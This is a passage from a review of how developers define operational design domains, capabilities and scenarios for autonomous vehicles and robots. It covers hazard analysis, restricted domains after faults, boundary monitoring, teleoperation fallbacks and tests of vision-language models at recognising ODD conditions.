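SACE is less explicit about capabilities, the third description. It lists the domain model and the operating scenarios as inputs to this stage, but not the definition of the system's capabilities. Instead, capabilities come in through the list of options and the analyst's judgement about which of them are possible. An analyst could therefore include a manoeuvre that the robot cannot perform. Osborne and Hawkins put more weight on capabilities. In developing their own robot, they could derive meaningful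 safety requirements only by considering all three descriptions together.

The tables also grow quickly. Each additional yes-or-no fact about the environment multiplies the number of combinations by four, because it can be true or false in reality and, independently, true or false in the world model. The robot's 16 combinations become 64 if the analysts also consider whether a child is nearby, and 256 if they add whether the floor is wet. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that too much detail in the domain model makes the analysis intractable, while too little can hide differences that matter. They offer no formula for the right amount, and expect developers to revise the level of detail as they learn more. They suggest checking the resulting list of hazardous scenarios through an independent review or further analysis, such as simulation.

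### From conditions to driving behaviours

The SACE analysis begins with scenarios that somebody has already written down. Shinde and colleagues, who work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, propose a way to derive both behaviours and scenarios from the ODD. They start from a model associated with the German research project PEGASUS, which describes the road environment in six layers:

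1. Road geometry
2. Road furniture and traffic rules
3. Temporary changes
4. Moving objects
5. Environmental conditions
6. Digital information

The paper distinguishes highways, urban roads and hubs because different layers dominate in each. A hub is a facility such as a depot, where vehicles move slowly, follow the site's own rules as well as traffic law, and receive their bay assignments digitally. The taxonomy contains 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for urban roads and five for hubs.

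A standard template records what triggers a behaviour, when it begins and ends, what the vehicle must detect, which metrics apply and how the requirements vary with the ODD. Shinde and colleagues complete it for one behaviour in each setting. For urban roads, they choose a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without a dedicated signal phase for turning. The vehicle needs a larger gap in the traffic when visibility is poor. If the domain has no traffic lights, the vehicle also needs the ability to negotiate with other road users, guided only by norms of behaviour.

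To generate scenarios, Shinde and colleagues cross the behaviours with the conditions:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

Here b is a behaviour, ω is a combination of values from the six layers, and ⊗ means that the vehicle performs the behaviour under those conditions. The result is a family of related scenarios.

In a worked example by Shinde and colleagues, an automated vehicle travels in the left lane of a three-lane highway at night in the rain. The lanes are 3.6 m wide and the road's friction coefficient is 0.6. An obstacle forces the vehicle to move to the centre lane just as another vehicle cuts into that lane, leaving 1.5 seconds to a collision. To pass the test, the automated vehicle must keep a minimum time to collision, stay within a limit on sideways acceleration and settle near the centre of the lane within three seconds. Rain and darkness raise the required minimum time to collision by 20%,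 a figure they describe as illustrative.

The paper calls the result a concrete, executable scenario, but most of the pass criteria are still symbols without values. A test engineer would have to supply the minimum time to collision and the acceleration limit before running it. The number of combinations is also a problem. If each of the six layers had only five possible settings, there would be 15,625 combinations for each behaviour and 328,125 for all 21. The paper leaves to future work a score for how well a set of tests covers these combinations.

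Combining behaviours with conditions partly addresses an older criticism. In *Defining operating scenarios*, Hawkins points out that a list of competencies from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lacks the detailed scenarios that hazard analysis requires. NHTSA itself describes its competencies as necessary but by no means sufficient. Hawkins recommends defining the ODD first, then defining scenarios to cover it, then checking how much of it they cover.

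The method can't generate a scenario for a behaviour that is missing from the list. The NHTSA competencies include responding to work zones and to people directing traffic, but none of the 21 behaviours covers either. Roadworks could still appear as a condition, for example during a lane change, but no combination would test whether the vehicle obeys a police officer's hand signals.

Shinde and colleagues say that the taxonomy is illustrative and incomplete, and that it does not describe how Torc validates its products. They report no test of whether it finds more hazards than another method. Their main practical evidence is that they used it to specify rules for a program that selects a vehicle's trajectory, so it is at least usable. The paper states that hubs have the highest proportion of behaviours that involve both steering and speed control, but its own table gives one in five for hubs,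 two in eight for urban roads and three in eight for highways.

### Searching for edge cases with language models

Another approach is to search for scenarios in which the system fails. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to look for edge cases, by which they mean rare situations at the boundaries of the ODD. They tested a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The whole process runs on a laptop:

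1. A language model receives descriptions of the environment, the robot, the safety requirements and the task, and drafts four layouts of tiles and obstacles.
2. A second model criticises the drafts and the first revises them. Hodge and colleagues use two different models because a single model tended to favour its own work.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and a simulator runs each layout 50 times.
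4. If the robot completes 45 or fewer of the runs, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the program asks for similar layouts. Otherwise, it asks for something unlike the recent ones.

A small side experiment shows that the scenarios depend on the other two descriptions. The model produced obstacles larger than the rules allowed when it lacked the description of the environment, and it placed obstacles on the robot's starting point when it lacked the description of the robot. These layouts lie outside S(D, T), so a failure in one of them would not show that the robot is unsafe within its domain.

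In the main experiment, Hodge and colleagues compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran each scenario 50 times. One generator placed one to ten obstacles and the other placed five to ten. The robot completed about four-fifths of its runs in the random scenarios. In the language models' scenarios, it completed a smaller share, had more collisions and took longer paths. The random generators covered the room better, while the language models tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions, in patterns such as circles and blocking lines.

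The comparison doesn't establish that the patterns caused the extra failures, because the language models' scenarios usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and crowded rooms with many stops are harder anyway. A third random generator that always used those maximum numbers would have separated the effect of clever placement from that of clutter. Some of the language models' scenarios also contained more than ten obstacles, despite explicit instructions, so some of the failures may have occurred outside the permitted conditions. Hodge and colleagues propose an automatic check to catch such scenarios.

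They also hope to use the scenarios' written descriptions to work out what triggers a failure. Two of the three worst scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which is a plausible trigger. But the descriptions are an unreliable guide to difficulty. One of these two scenarios was a revision of the other and was described as having fewer obstacles near the start and better reliability. Collisions did fall, from 144 to 89 over 50 runs, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs, up from 2. In another scenario, obstacles supposedly blocked the most direct routes, yet the robot completed it without a collision.

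The experiment did expose missing abilities. The robot has no rear-facing sensor, which is a problem when it has to reverse out of a blocked space. It also cannot recognise that it is boxed in, so it either keeps trying to get out until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside. An engineer could train it further, add a sensor or exclude tightly packed rooms from its domain.

Hodge and colleagues regard the method as a supplement to random testing. They have tried it in one simulated room, where obstacles move only when the robot pushes them, so it has not yet produced a scenario like the one in which an object approaches at 5 m/s.

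## Developing the three descriptions together

People and language models can search for failures only in what the descriptions cover. Developers therefore have to start deciding how much detail to include before they know which details matter.

### How much detail is enough

If an entry for "doors" omits their material, an analyst has no reason to ask about translucent doors, which a laser may miss. Similarly, an analyst can overlook children if the entry just says "people". Hawkins and colleagues also warn against including too much.

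Osborne and Hawkins consider what would happen if developers tried to list everything at the start. The developers would describe each person in the building by height, body type, age, clothing and headgear, and each piece of furniture by type, size, regularity of shape, colour, texture and opacity. Even with only two values each, the six furniture properties would expand the office robot's decision table from 16 combinations to 65,536. Many of these would differ only in something like colour that has no effect on safety.

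A long list also affects the design. Osborne and Hawkins expect that developers would then require the robot to detect and classify everything on the list, and would choose sensors and collect training data to match. The robot could end up with expensive abilities it doesn't need. Its software might also overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training examples and doing worse on new ones.

The preferred approach starts with a minimal description of the operational domain. For a robot in an office, the first draft might state only that moving objects can be biological or mechanical, and that static objects include furniture, walls, floors and doors. At this stage developers know that the robot has to detect objects to keep its distance from them, but not whether it has to tell a chair from a box.

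Moisture is one of their examples of an entry that can be detailed later. The danger may be water on the ground, which can come from a spill as well as from rain, or drops on a camera lens. Which of these matters depends on the grip of the tyres and the type of camera, so developers should choose both before they replace "moisture" with something more specific, such as "rainfall".

Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) hold that developers must define an ODD completely and consistently, because system requirements, tests and the safety case all depend on it. Developers can still start with a rough draft, as long as they complete the description before anyone relies on it.

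A more serious objection is that a rough description can hide the hazard that would have prompted someone to add detail. If the model contains only "doors", the team will consider what the doors are made of only if someone happens to know that laser light passes through glass. A long list can serve as a reminder. A drone project prompted one such list, *Comprehensive multi-environment operational design domain taxonomy for intelligent systems safety design*, because the existing literature dealt mainly with road vehicles. Developers could review a list like this and copy only the relevant entries into their own model. Osborne and Hawkins present the long list and the short draft as opposites and don't discuss this compromise, which seems better than either.

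### The York spiral

Osborne and Hawkins took the shape of their method from Barry Boehm's spiral model of software development, published in 1988. Developers go round four steps repeatedly:

1. They make a design decision, such as which sensor to use.
2. They update the domain model, the capabilities and the scenarios to reflect it.
3. They carry out a safety analysis of all three together.
4. They write or revise the safety requirements. They also define any reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions or a restricted way of operating for when a fault or a change in the environment makes the full domain unsafe.

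The requirements and restrictions lead to further design decisions, which start the next iteration. Developers add detail to the descriptions only when a decision or an analysis shows a need for it.

The method's one firm rule is that a change to any element of the operating context requires developers to reassess all the others. For example, if a company chooses a low-grade camera to save money, the capability description must include the camera's poor performance in dim light. Developers then have to check whether the domain contains dim corridors and whether the robot goes down one in any scenario. If they updated only the capability description, all three documents might look correct, but the robot could still drive into someone.

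Osborne and Hawkins divide the capability description into static and real-time knowledge, a distinction they borrow from work by Khastgir and colleagues on drivers' trust in automation. Static knowledge covers what the system can and can't do by design, including any limits set by a cheap camera. Real-time knowledge covers the data the system will supply to a human operator or monitoring program while it runs. Khastgir's scheme also includes what users already believe about a system, for example from its marketing, but Osborne and Hawkins leave this out because it adds little to a description of capabilities.

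The reassessment rule is demanding, but Osborne and Hawkins don't specify how thorough each reassessment must be or how developers can tell when they have done enough of them. SACE is similar at a larger scale, since developers can return to an earlier stage from any of its eight stages. For instance, design work may expose a hazard that they missed when they first looked for hazards.

### Three objects in the dark

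Osborne and Hawkins tried the spiral on delivery robots that their university was developing. People would be able to call a robot from anywhere in the building and give it a small package to deliver elsewhere.

The team started with only this concept, so the descriptions were rough. The capabilities were the generic ones of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The scenarios came from use cases, with their exceptions and preconditions. The domain model contained rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, and the rooms had walls, floors and doors. The robots would work for part of a normal working day.

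Even simple scenarios soon became hard to write down. For a robot following a planned path, the paper lists 12 possible complications, including a blind corner, a flat battery and a sender the robot can't reach. If any of these could occur together, there would be 4,096 combinations. Osborne and Hawkins found it easier to draw scenarios as activity diagrams, which are flowcharts of steps and choices, than to maintain them as text.

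The team first analysed the robot's decisions, then carried out a hazard and operability study, which examines what would happen if each part of a system deviated from its intended behaviour. The resulting requirements mainly concerned keeping a minimum distance from objects. The robot would also have to detect moving objects within a set range, as well as certain static objects that might cause trouble for the available sensors.

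The team began the second turn by choosing sensors, an operating system and detection software. They could then add to the capability description how the robot would sense and decide. They took values for the angle, brightness and temperature of the light from the building's design. They also added to the domain model three objects that were difficult for the chosen sensors: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container.

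In a laboratory, the team tested whether the sensors could detect these objects as the level, temperature and angle of the light varied, down to complete darkness. No single sensor detected all three objects under every lighting condition. The team concluded that the robot needs at least its LiDAR and a "point cloud" (a set of measured points in three-dimensional space) to detect static objects in complete darkness. The paper doesn't identify the device that produced the point cloud.

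This finding went into the safety requirements and also showed which combinations of lighting and sensor faults would take the robot outside its operational domain. The robot therefore needed to monitor its own sensors and the light around it. The team decided to acquire monitoring equipment, which began a third round of revisions.

Neither a list of sensors nor a list of office furniture would have revealed the need for two sensors in the dark. The tests are weak evidence, though. Osborne and Hawkins only summarise them, without detection rates or the number of trials, so it is unclear whether a sensor that "failed" did so once or every time. The tests also covered only objects that the team already expected to be difficult, so they could not have revealed a fourth difficult object that nobody suspected. Opacity is on the long list of properties that Osborne and Hawkins rejected, so working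 through that list might also have led them to the transparent container.

### Arguing that the context is complete

At some point developers have to stop adding detail and argue that they have enough. SACE provides a pattern for this argument, in which each claim rests on the claims indented below it:

- The operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation.
  - The domain model correctly defines where the system can safely perform its tasks.
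    - The model includes everything in the surroundings that could affect safe performance.
    - The model describes each of these elements in appropriate detail.
  - The developers have completely and correctly identified the relevant operating scenarios.

The claim about scenarios and the claim that the domain model includes everything relevant each rest on a validation report. For the claim about detail, the only evidence in the pattern is the domain model itself. An assessor could see from the model that it lists the material of the doors, but not that their thickness is irrelevant. Hawkins and colleagues do tell developers to validate the level of detail, so this gap is in the diagram more than in the process. But a team that only filled in the diagram could miss it.

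At this stage, Hawkins and colleagues ask for validation reports on the domain model and the scenarios, but not on the capability description, which enters the argument only as context. Evidence that the system has the capabilities described must come from later work. The York robot's capability description was partly a guess until the team tested the sensors, and the claim that the robot could work safely throughout the office depended on that guess.

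Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experienced people with a range of backgrounds review the scenarios to validate them. A strict format makes the scenarios easier to review, and simulations help reviewers picture them. Developers can also compare the list of scenarios with field data from autonomous systems to see whether those systems encountered anything missing from it.

Field data can reveal gaps in a list but can't prove that none remain. Suppose developers record *n* independent encounters and find every one of them on their list. If a share *p* of all encounters were missing from the list, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 encounters without a surprise, developers couldn't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that one encounter in 1,000 is missing. At that rate, a shuttle with 500 encounters a day would meet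 a missing one every two days on average. Most of these might be harmless. However, the calculation assumes that future encounters resemble the recorded ones, which may not be true on a new route.

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to keep the number of unidentified scenarios as small as possible, but offer no way to measure it. They conclude that an autonomous system must be resilient enough to adapt safely to events that nobody planned for. The word "completely" in the pattern therefore can't have its ordinary meaning on an open road, where in practice developers can show only that they looked hard and found no more scenarios.

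### Should the ODD limit the safety analysis?

In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) instead use the ODD to limit the scope of the safety case and verification. Developers start from a use case, work out which operating conditions it involves, and make the ODD large enough to contain them all. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish research project behind the paper, gives the example of a truck that drives itself on the highway after a person has driven it out of a terminal. The model of such a use case has to be exhaustive, but Warg considers it adequate if it is based on representative data.

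Limiting the analysis to the ODD makes sense only if the vehicle stays inside it. Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose four strategies for keeping it there, and developers choose one for each condition. They can build the limit into the feature (such as a top speed of 60 km/h), have the vehicle check the condition before it accepts a trip, define the condition statically, or have sensors measure it during the drive.

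Osborne and Hawkins think this is the wrong way round, because the analysis must always be complete, while the model of the domain needs only as much detail as the analysis requires. For example, if an ODD omits occluded areas, an analyst who stays within its terms has no reason to consider the danger to the pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. An analyst who follows the York method can add occluded areas to the ODD, but only after thinking of them.

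The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues also use the domain model to reduce the number of scenarios a system must handle, and nobody proposes analysing roads that an airport shuttle will never use. Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that Gyllenhammar and colleagues require complete and correct models for their approach. It seems reasonable to use the ODD to set the limits of the analysis of normal operation, and to use the analysis to determine how much detail the ODD needs within those limits.

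Warg challenges York's approach at a more basic level, arguing that there are too many operational situations to list during risk assessment. Warg also considers listing them unnecessary, because a vehicle can reduce risk through its own driving decisions, such as slowing down, and developers can reduce it further by choosing a suitable ODD.

Warg, Skoglund and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose to begin with a budget of harm instead. Developers set a maximum frequency for each level of severity, from minor incidents to deaths, and sort all possible incidents into types. For deaths, the requirement amounts to

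f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ ≤ B

where f is the permitted frequency of each type of incident, p is the share of those incidents that kill someone, and B is the budget for deaths. Suppose a developer permits one collision with a pedestrian in every 10 million hours of driving, and one such collision in ten is fatal. This type of incident then uses up one death per 100 million hours.

This scheme is attractive because its list of incident types can be complete by definition. "Collision with a pedestrian" includes collisions that nobody imagined, which no list of scenarios can do. But to show that the vehicle will meet the permitted frequencies, developers still need to know how it behaves in the situations that lead to collisions. Warg accepts that they will analyse situations when they design the solution. Any scenarios they fail to identify therefore leave f uncertain. The budget also depends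 on the operating context. If developers raise the ODD's speed limit, a larger share of collisions will be fatal, and the old frequencies may no longer be good enough.

Gyllenhammar's later paper with de Campos and Törngren, *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (2026), gives the ODD the more specific role of supporting the models and assumptions behind a vehicle's quantitative safety requirements.

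### Evidence from other projects and from companies

Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge most of their method's weaknesses. They have applied it only once, they build the models by hand, and they say that the necessary integration with safety engineering practice doesn't yet exist. They also want to complete more turns of the spiral before expressing confidence in it over a system's whole life. They are less cautious in claiming that the method prevents an explosion of information. The claim is plausible, but they didn't compare the method with another or count how many entries each would have produced.

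Software could take over some of the manual work. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) demonstrates models in SysML, a standard diagramming language for engineers. One model links a hidden-pedestrian scenario to the road markings and other surroundings, and to the people the car might affect. Developers will probably need links like these to apply the reassessment rule on a large project, because no one can reread every document after every change.

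Other groups have since applied or adapted SACE. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana et al., 2024) presents a safety case for a robotic glovebox, which would let operators process nuclear material from a distance. The robotic system exists and is being trialled, but the AI in the safety case is hypothetical. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) introduces SACRED, a method for railways that draws heavily on SACE. It is meant for systems that are still concepts, so that a company can find out whether an autonomous train is feasible before spending a lot on it. These projects suggest that the approach makes sense to engineers outside York. They can't show whether it leads to safer systems, since neither concerns an autonomous system in service.

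The best evidence on what companies actually do comes from *Setting AI in context* by Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022). They interviewed 13 people for about an hour each: seven from two automotive suppliers, four from three vehicle manufacturers, one from a Japanese research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of them then joined a focus group that checked the findings.

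The interviewees didn't agree on where to begin. One described starting with the use case, exploring its context, and deriving the ODD from that. Another described starting with an initial ODD and keeping only the most relevant use cases that fit it. As this interviewee's team learns more about what the system can do, it widens the ODD and adds use cases, going "back and forth" until they match. This is close to the York spiral, which suggests that at least some engineers had arrived at a similar method in their own work.

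The spiral should address many of the reported problems. Developers sometimes discovered only during development that the context had changed, and often had no feedback loop for checking whether the change was acceptable. The engineers who wrote the driving functions had too little say in defining the context, although they knew most about the technology's limits. Interviewees also knew of no standard way to tell whether an ODD was complete, and the spiral does not solve this problem either.

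Uncertainty about the context also made companies cautious, so they tended to start with a very restricted ODD and extend it in small steps as they proved each step safe. This could make development and testing unnecessarily long. York's advice to start with a rough description doesn't mean starting with a small domain, since a developer can describe a whole office in a few words.

The study is small, and most of the interviews took place at one supplier. It also predates ISO 34503, so the complaint that the industry has no standard format for an ODD may now apply less. A standard format alone would not easily meet the interviewees' other requests. One interviewee wanted developers to use hazard analysis to decide how large an ODD should be, as Osborne and Hawkins recommend. Most interviewees also wanted a description of the conditions beyond the ODD in which a vehicle performs less well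 but is still safe.

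## Leaving the domain during operation

A vehicle's domain, abilities and scenarios can stop matching during a trip. A failed sensor removes some of the vehicle's abilities, and a storm weakens others. A new task can also cause a mismatch. If a dispatcher sends the airport shuttle to an extra stop across a busy road, the shuttle has to judge gaps in fast traffic, which it may be able to do only in good visibility. In all these cases, the vehicle is safe in fewer conditions than before.

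### Restricting the domain after a fault

Stopping whenever something fails strands a vehicle's passengers and may leave it in a dangerous place. Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the vehicle store a representation of its ODD and change it during the drive to match its remaining abilities. In a paper the same year, Colwell and colleagues called the resulting smaller set of conditions a restricted operational domain. A car whose detection range has shortened can continue within those conditions and may finish its trip.

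*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a design in which health monitors check the vehicle's subsystems and a manager program uses their reports to work out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is within those restrictions, and a supervisor program selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre. These programs sit in a layer above the driving software. The paper argues that the driving software must also be able to adjust its behaviour to the restrictions. Colwell built a proof of concept for the University of Waterloo's research vehicle.

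In this scheme, only changes in the system trigger a restriction. Osborne and Hawkins add changes in the environment, alone and in combination with faults. The stopping-distance formula shows why combinations matter. Suppose a fault leaves a shuttle with only short-range sensors, which detect obstacles at 15 m. With the earlier reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², it can stop in time for a stationary obstacle at up to 33 km/h. On a wet road, where braking falls to 2 m/s², the limit is 24.5 km/h. A program that accounted for only the sensor fault would still permit 33 km/h in the rain, a speed from which the shuttle needs about 25 m to stop.

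SACE calls the result a reduced operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers can restrict the capability instead of the conditions. When a car on a highway reaches emergency roadworks, it could keep driving itself at a lower speed, or it could keep its normal speed but only stay in its lane and leave everything else to the driver. Engineers could also combine the two restrictions. The lane-keeping option requires a driver on board.

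Another of their examples is an insulin pump that loses contact with the patient's electronic records. It may have to hold its infusion rate steady until the connection returns or a health professional steps in. This is safe only while the patient's needs stay the same, so a reduced domain may need a time limit.

The abilities a vehicle needs after a fault also depend on what it has to do next. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes between continuing to drive in a degraded mode and only reaching a minimal risk condition. Restrictions after a fault are temporary and apply to one vehicle, unlike a permanent change to the ODD or the withdrawal of Waymo, the robotaxi company, from freeways.

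### Darkness, failed lights and a failed camera

Osborne and Hawkins illustrate the combinations with a robot that has to work at all light levels. They set a threshold of 11 lux, which is very dim. If the light is at or below that level, the lighting has failed and the robot's infrared camera fails too, the robot is effectively blind. They describe only this worst case in detail, but the rest of the analysis might look like this:

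| Daylight | Lamps | Infrared camera | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 11 lux | Working or failed | Working or failed | Full domain |
| 11 lux or less | Working | Working | Full domain |
| 11 lux or less | Working | Failed | Reduced domain |
| 11 lux or less | Failed | Working | Reduced domain |
| 11 lux or less | Failed | Failed | Unsafe |

The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the health of the camera and the state of the lamps. It needs all three because it can cope with darkness, a broken lamp or a broken camera if nothing else is wrong. In the two reduced rows, the robot is one failure away from being blind, so it should already be moving slowly enough to stop safely if that failure occurs.

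The table treats the 11 lux as daylight because working lamps would usually keep the total light above that level. Osborne and Hawkins don't explain how they chose the figure. "Blind" may also be too strong, since a LiDAR supplies its own light. However, LiDAR alone wasn't enough in their laboratory tests.

The robot also needs "secondary monitoring". If it is supposed to slow down in the dark, a monitor has to check that it has slowed down, and engineers have to decide what happens if it hasn't. The same monitors must detect when the robot is back in its full domain and can return to normal speed.

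### Choosing what to measure

Osborne and Hawkins advise engineers to monitor the direct cause of danger, such as a covered lens or a loss of friction, instead of the rain that produces it. Reliable devices can detect both, but nobody can reliably forecast rain at an exact location. Once rain has started, it may be too late to respond. A lens monitor would also detect mud, which a rain gauge would miss, and would let the robot keep working in drizzle that leaves the lens clear.

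But a direct measurement gives little warning. By the time water has covered the lens, the robot has lost some of its ability to detect people. If rain is approaching, a vehicle may have several minutes to find somewhere to stop. It therefore seems sensible to let the covered lens trigger the restriction and to use rain as an early warning, especially for vehicles that can't stop safely at short notice.

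A single threshold can also make the robot change mode too often. Suppose its lamps have failed and fast-moving clouds change the daylight from 12 lux to 10, 12, 10, 13 and then 16. With one threshold at 11 lux, the robot changes mode four times. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. If the robot enters the reduced domain at 11 lux but leaves it only at 15 lux, it changes mode twice. However, it also spends more time moving slowly when it could safely go faster. Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting hysteresis so that the system recognises the boundary early, and perhaps treating the system as outside the domain for a minimum period.

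### Recognising the boundary

A system may leave its domain before any monitor responds. Flash flooding can reach a car without warning, and an agricultural robot allowed to work in rain but not snow can struggle to tell when sleet has become snow. SACE's seventh stage covers operation outside the domain. Developers describe the conditions there, as far as they can imagine them, and look for hazardous scenarios. For example, if severe weather blows a drone out to sea and it loses contact with its base, landing at once may be a bad idea.

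Developers then decide how the system will recognise the boundary. A car whose ODD limits rainfall may have no rain sensor except the one that controls its wipers. It can treat the switch to rapid wiping as a proxy for the limit, and Hawkins and colleagues accept this proxy because rapid wiping begins in lighter rain than the ODD's maximum.

They also call for margins, without giving a formula for their size. If a condition gets steadily worse, a simple rule is

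θ = L − e − r(t₁ + t₂)

where θ is the reading at which the system must act, L is the limit in the ODD, e is the largest amount by which the sensor could read too low, and r is the fastest rate at which the condition could worsen. The system takes t₁ to recognise the reading and t₂ to reach a minimal risk condition.

The airport shuttle may operate only in rain below 2.5 mm/h. Suppose its sensor can read 0.5 mm/h too low, rain can intensify by 0.3 mm/h every minute, and the shuttle needs four minutes in total to recognise the problem and reach a safe place. Then θ is 0.8 mm/h, so the shuttle has to head for safety in much lighter rain than its ODD permits.

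Simplifying a boundary can also make it less safe. In another SACE example, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but its software uses the simpler rule of winds below 12 km/h. This rule leaves out gusts, so a wind of 10 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h satisfies it but breaks the original one. The same can happen when a domain has a gap in the middle. Hawkins and colleagues describe software that can look for tumours in patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because those are the ages in its training data. A rule of "40 to 85" would include patients between 45 and 65, for whom nobody has shown that the software works.

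SACE lists four cases for developers to check: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case, the system could recognise the boundary too early, too late, wrongly or not at all, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time. Testing can only sample a complicated boundary, so developers may need simulation and analysis as well.

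### Handing over or stopping

A system can be inside or outside its domain, and it can be operating autonomously or under human control. That gives four states and 12 possible transitions between them. Two should never happen, because they start autonomous operation outside the domain. Several others are safe only if a person can take control in time.

A ship that can steer itself only in wide channels may repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back on a waterway of varying width. Staying in autonomous mode in a narrow stretch is dangerous, but so is handing over unexpectedly in a wide one if the crew isn't ready. Choosing a route with wider channels would avoid some of these handovers.

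Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. At 100 km/h, the car covers almost a kilometre in that time. People who rarely take over also lose practice, and they are most likely to have to take over when conditions are difficult. An operator who misunderstands what the system is doing may override it when it is behaving safely.

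Developers therefore need a minimal risk strategy, a plan for reducing the danger when a system is outside its domain. An underwater vehicle that sinks below its permitted depth can come back up, but a car can't reverse a change in the weather that puts it outside its domain. Spacecraft have "safe modes" for periods without contact with the ground, in which they turn their solar panels towards the sun, point an antenna at the Earth and wait for commands. A road vehicle also has to protect its passengers and the people around it. Engineers usually judge whether a strategy is acceptable, but passengers and other road users bear the risk, so SACE asks developers to record which risks each group is prepared to accept.

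Finally, developers have to show that the strategy works. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides this claim into parts for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The truck must classify each condition correctly, determine that it has left its ODD, and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the action that brings it to a minimal risk condition. The paper suggests tracking how often trucks in service fail to detect snow. This is a useful addition to SACE, which covers only the period before deployment, but the trucks can't record snow they fail to detect, so their operator would need an independent record, such as weather station data.

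### Remote driving and lost connections

Another option is to let a remote operator take over when a car reaches the edge of its ODD. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that this can leave the car with no safe fallback. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD, and an operator starts to drive it through. If the connection fails, the operator can't control the car, and its automation isn't designed to work there.

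Braking in a straight line is a poor response to leaving the domain. Several members of the team had already simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road with a human driver behind it. They found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a human would.

Brettin and colleagues propose permitting remote driving only where the vehicle could still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. The domain for remote driving is then H ∩ M, where H is the set of conditions an operator can handle with a working connection and M is the set in which the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without one. They set this domain in advance, according to what the vehicle could do after the connection breaks, whereas Colwell's vehicle begins with its full ODD and restricts it when something breaks.

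They apply this to a highway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The automation can handle dry weather, remote driving can also handle rain, and neither can handle snow. A regulator might allow the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

The proposal is a conceptual argument, and Brettin and colleagues haven't tested it in a vehicle. Its advantage is that nobody has to guarantee a mobile network connection, which is probably impossible. But it removes much of the appeal of remote driving, because the vehicle needs enough automation to get itself to safety in places that are too difficult for its main driving system. Brettin and colleagues accept that such a vehicle is in effect already highly automated. They also accept that a vehicle or its operator might cross the boundary without detecting it, in which case the rule offers no protection.

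### Can AI recognise the boundary?

An ODD may contain hundreds of conditions, and training a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, could recognise these conditions without special training. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs and weather, and measured recall, the share of photographs for which a model named the right condition.

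They first tried nine ways of instructing GPT-4o. Recall was 0.40 when they gave it a plain list of the conditions, and 0.73 when they divided the task among five expert roles, such as weather and road markings, with instructions to reason step by step. Telling the model to recheck its answers reduced recall to 0.36. Telling it to start by identifying the type of road reduced recall to 0.22, probably because a mistake about the road led to further mistakes.

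The team then compared four models using the best instructions. They also tested the models on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes with fewer and more common categories. On that dataset they also measured precision, the share of reported items that were present.

| Model | Recall, 232 conditions | Recall, weather only | Recall, street scenes | Precision, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
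| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve as a car's only ODD sensor, though the models could help people check a route in advance. These are older models, so current ones may do considerably better. But the photographs were easier than many real scenes, since most showed daylight and each showed its condition clearly. The team also chose the best instructions using the same photographs it used to compare the models, which may have raised the scores a little. A moving car would have many images, but a model that misreads a worn road marking in one may well misread it in the next.

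False alarms matter too, because an unnecessary emergency stop in dense traffic is dangerous. Suppose a car is outside its ODD in one of every 1,000 checks, and its monitor detects 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 checks, it will detect 99 of the 100 real cases and raise 999 false alarms. More than 90% of its alarms will be false, even though it is right in 99% of checks.

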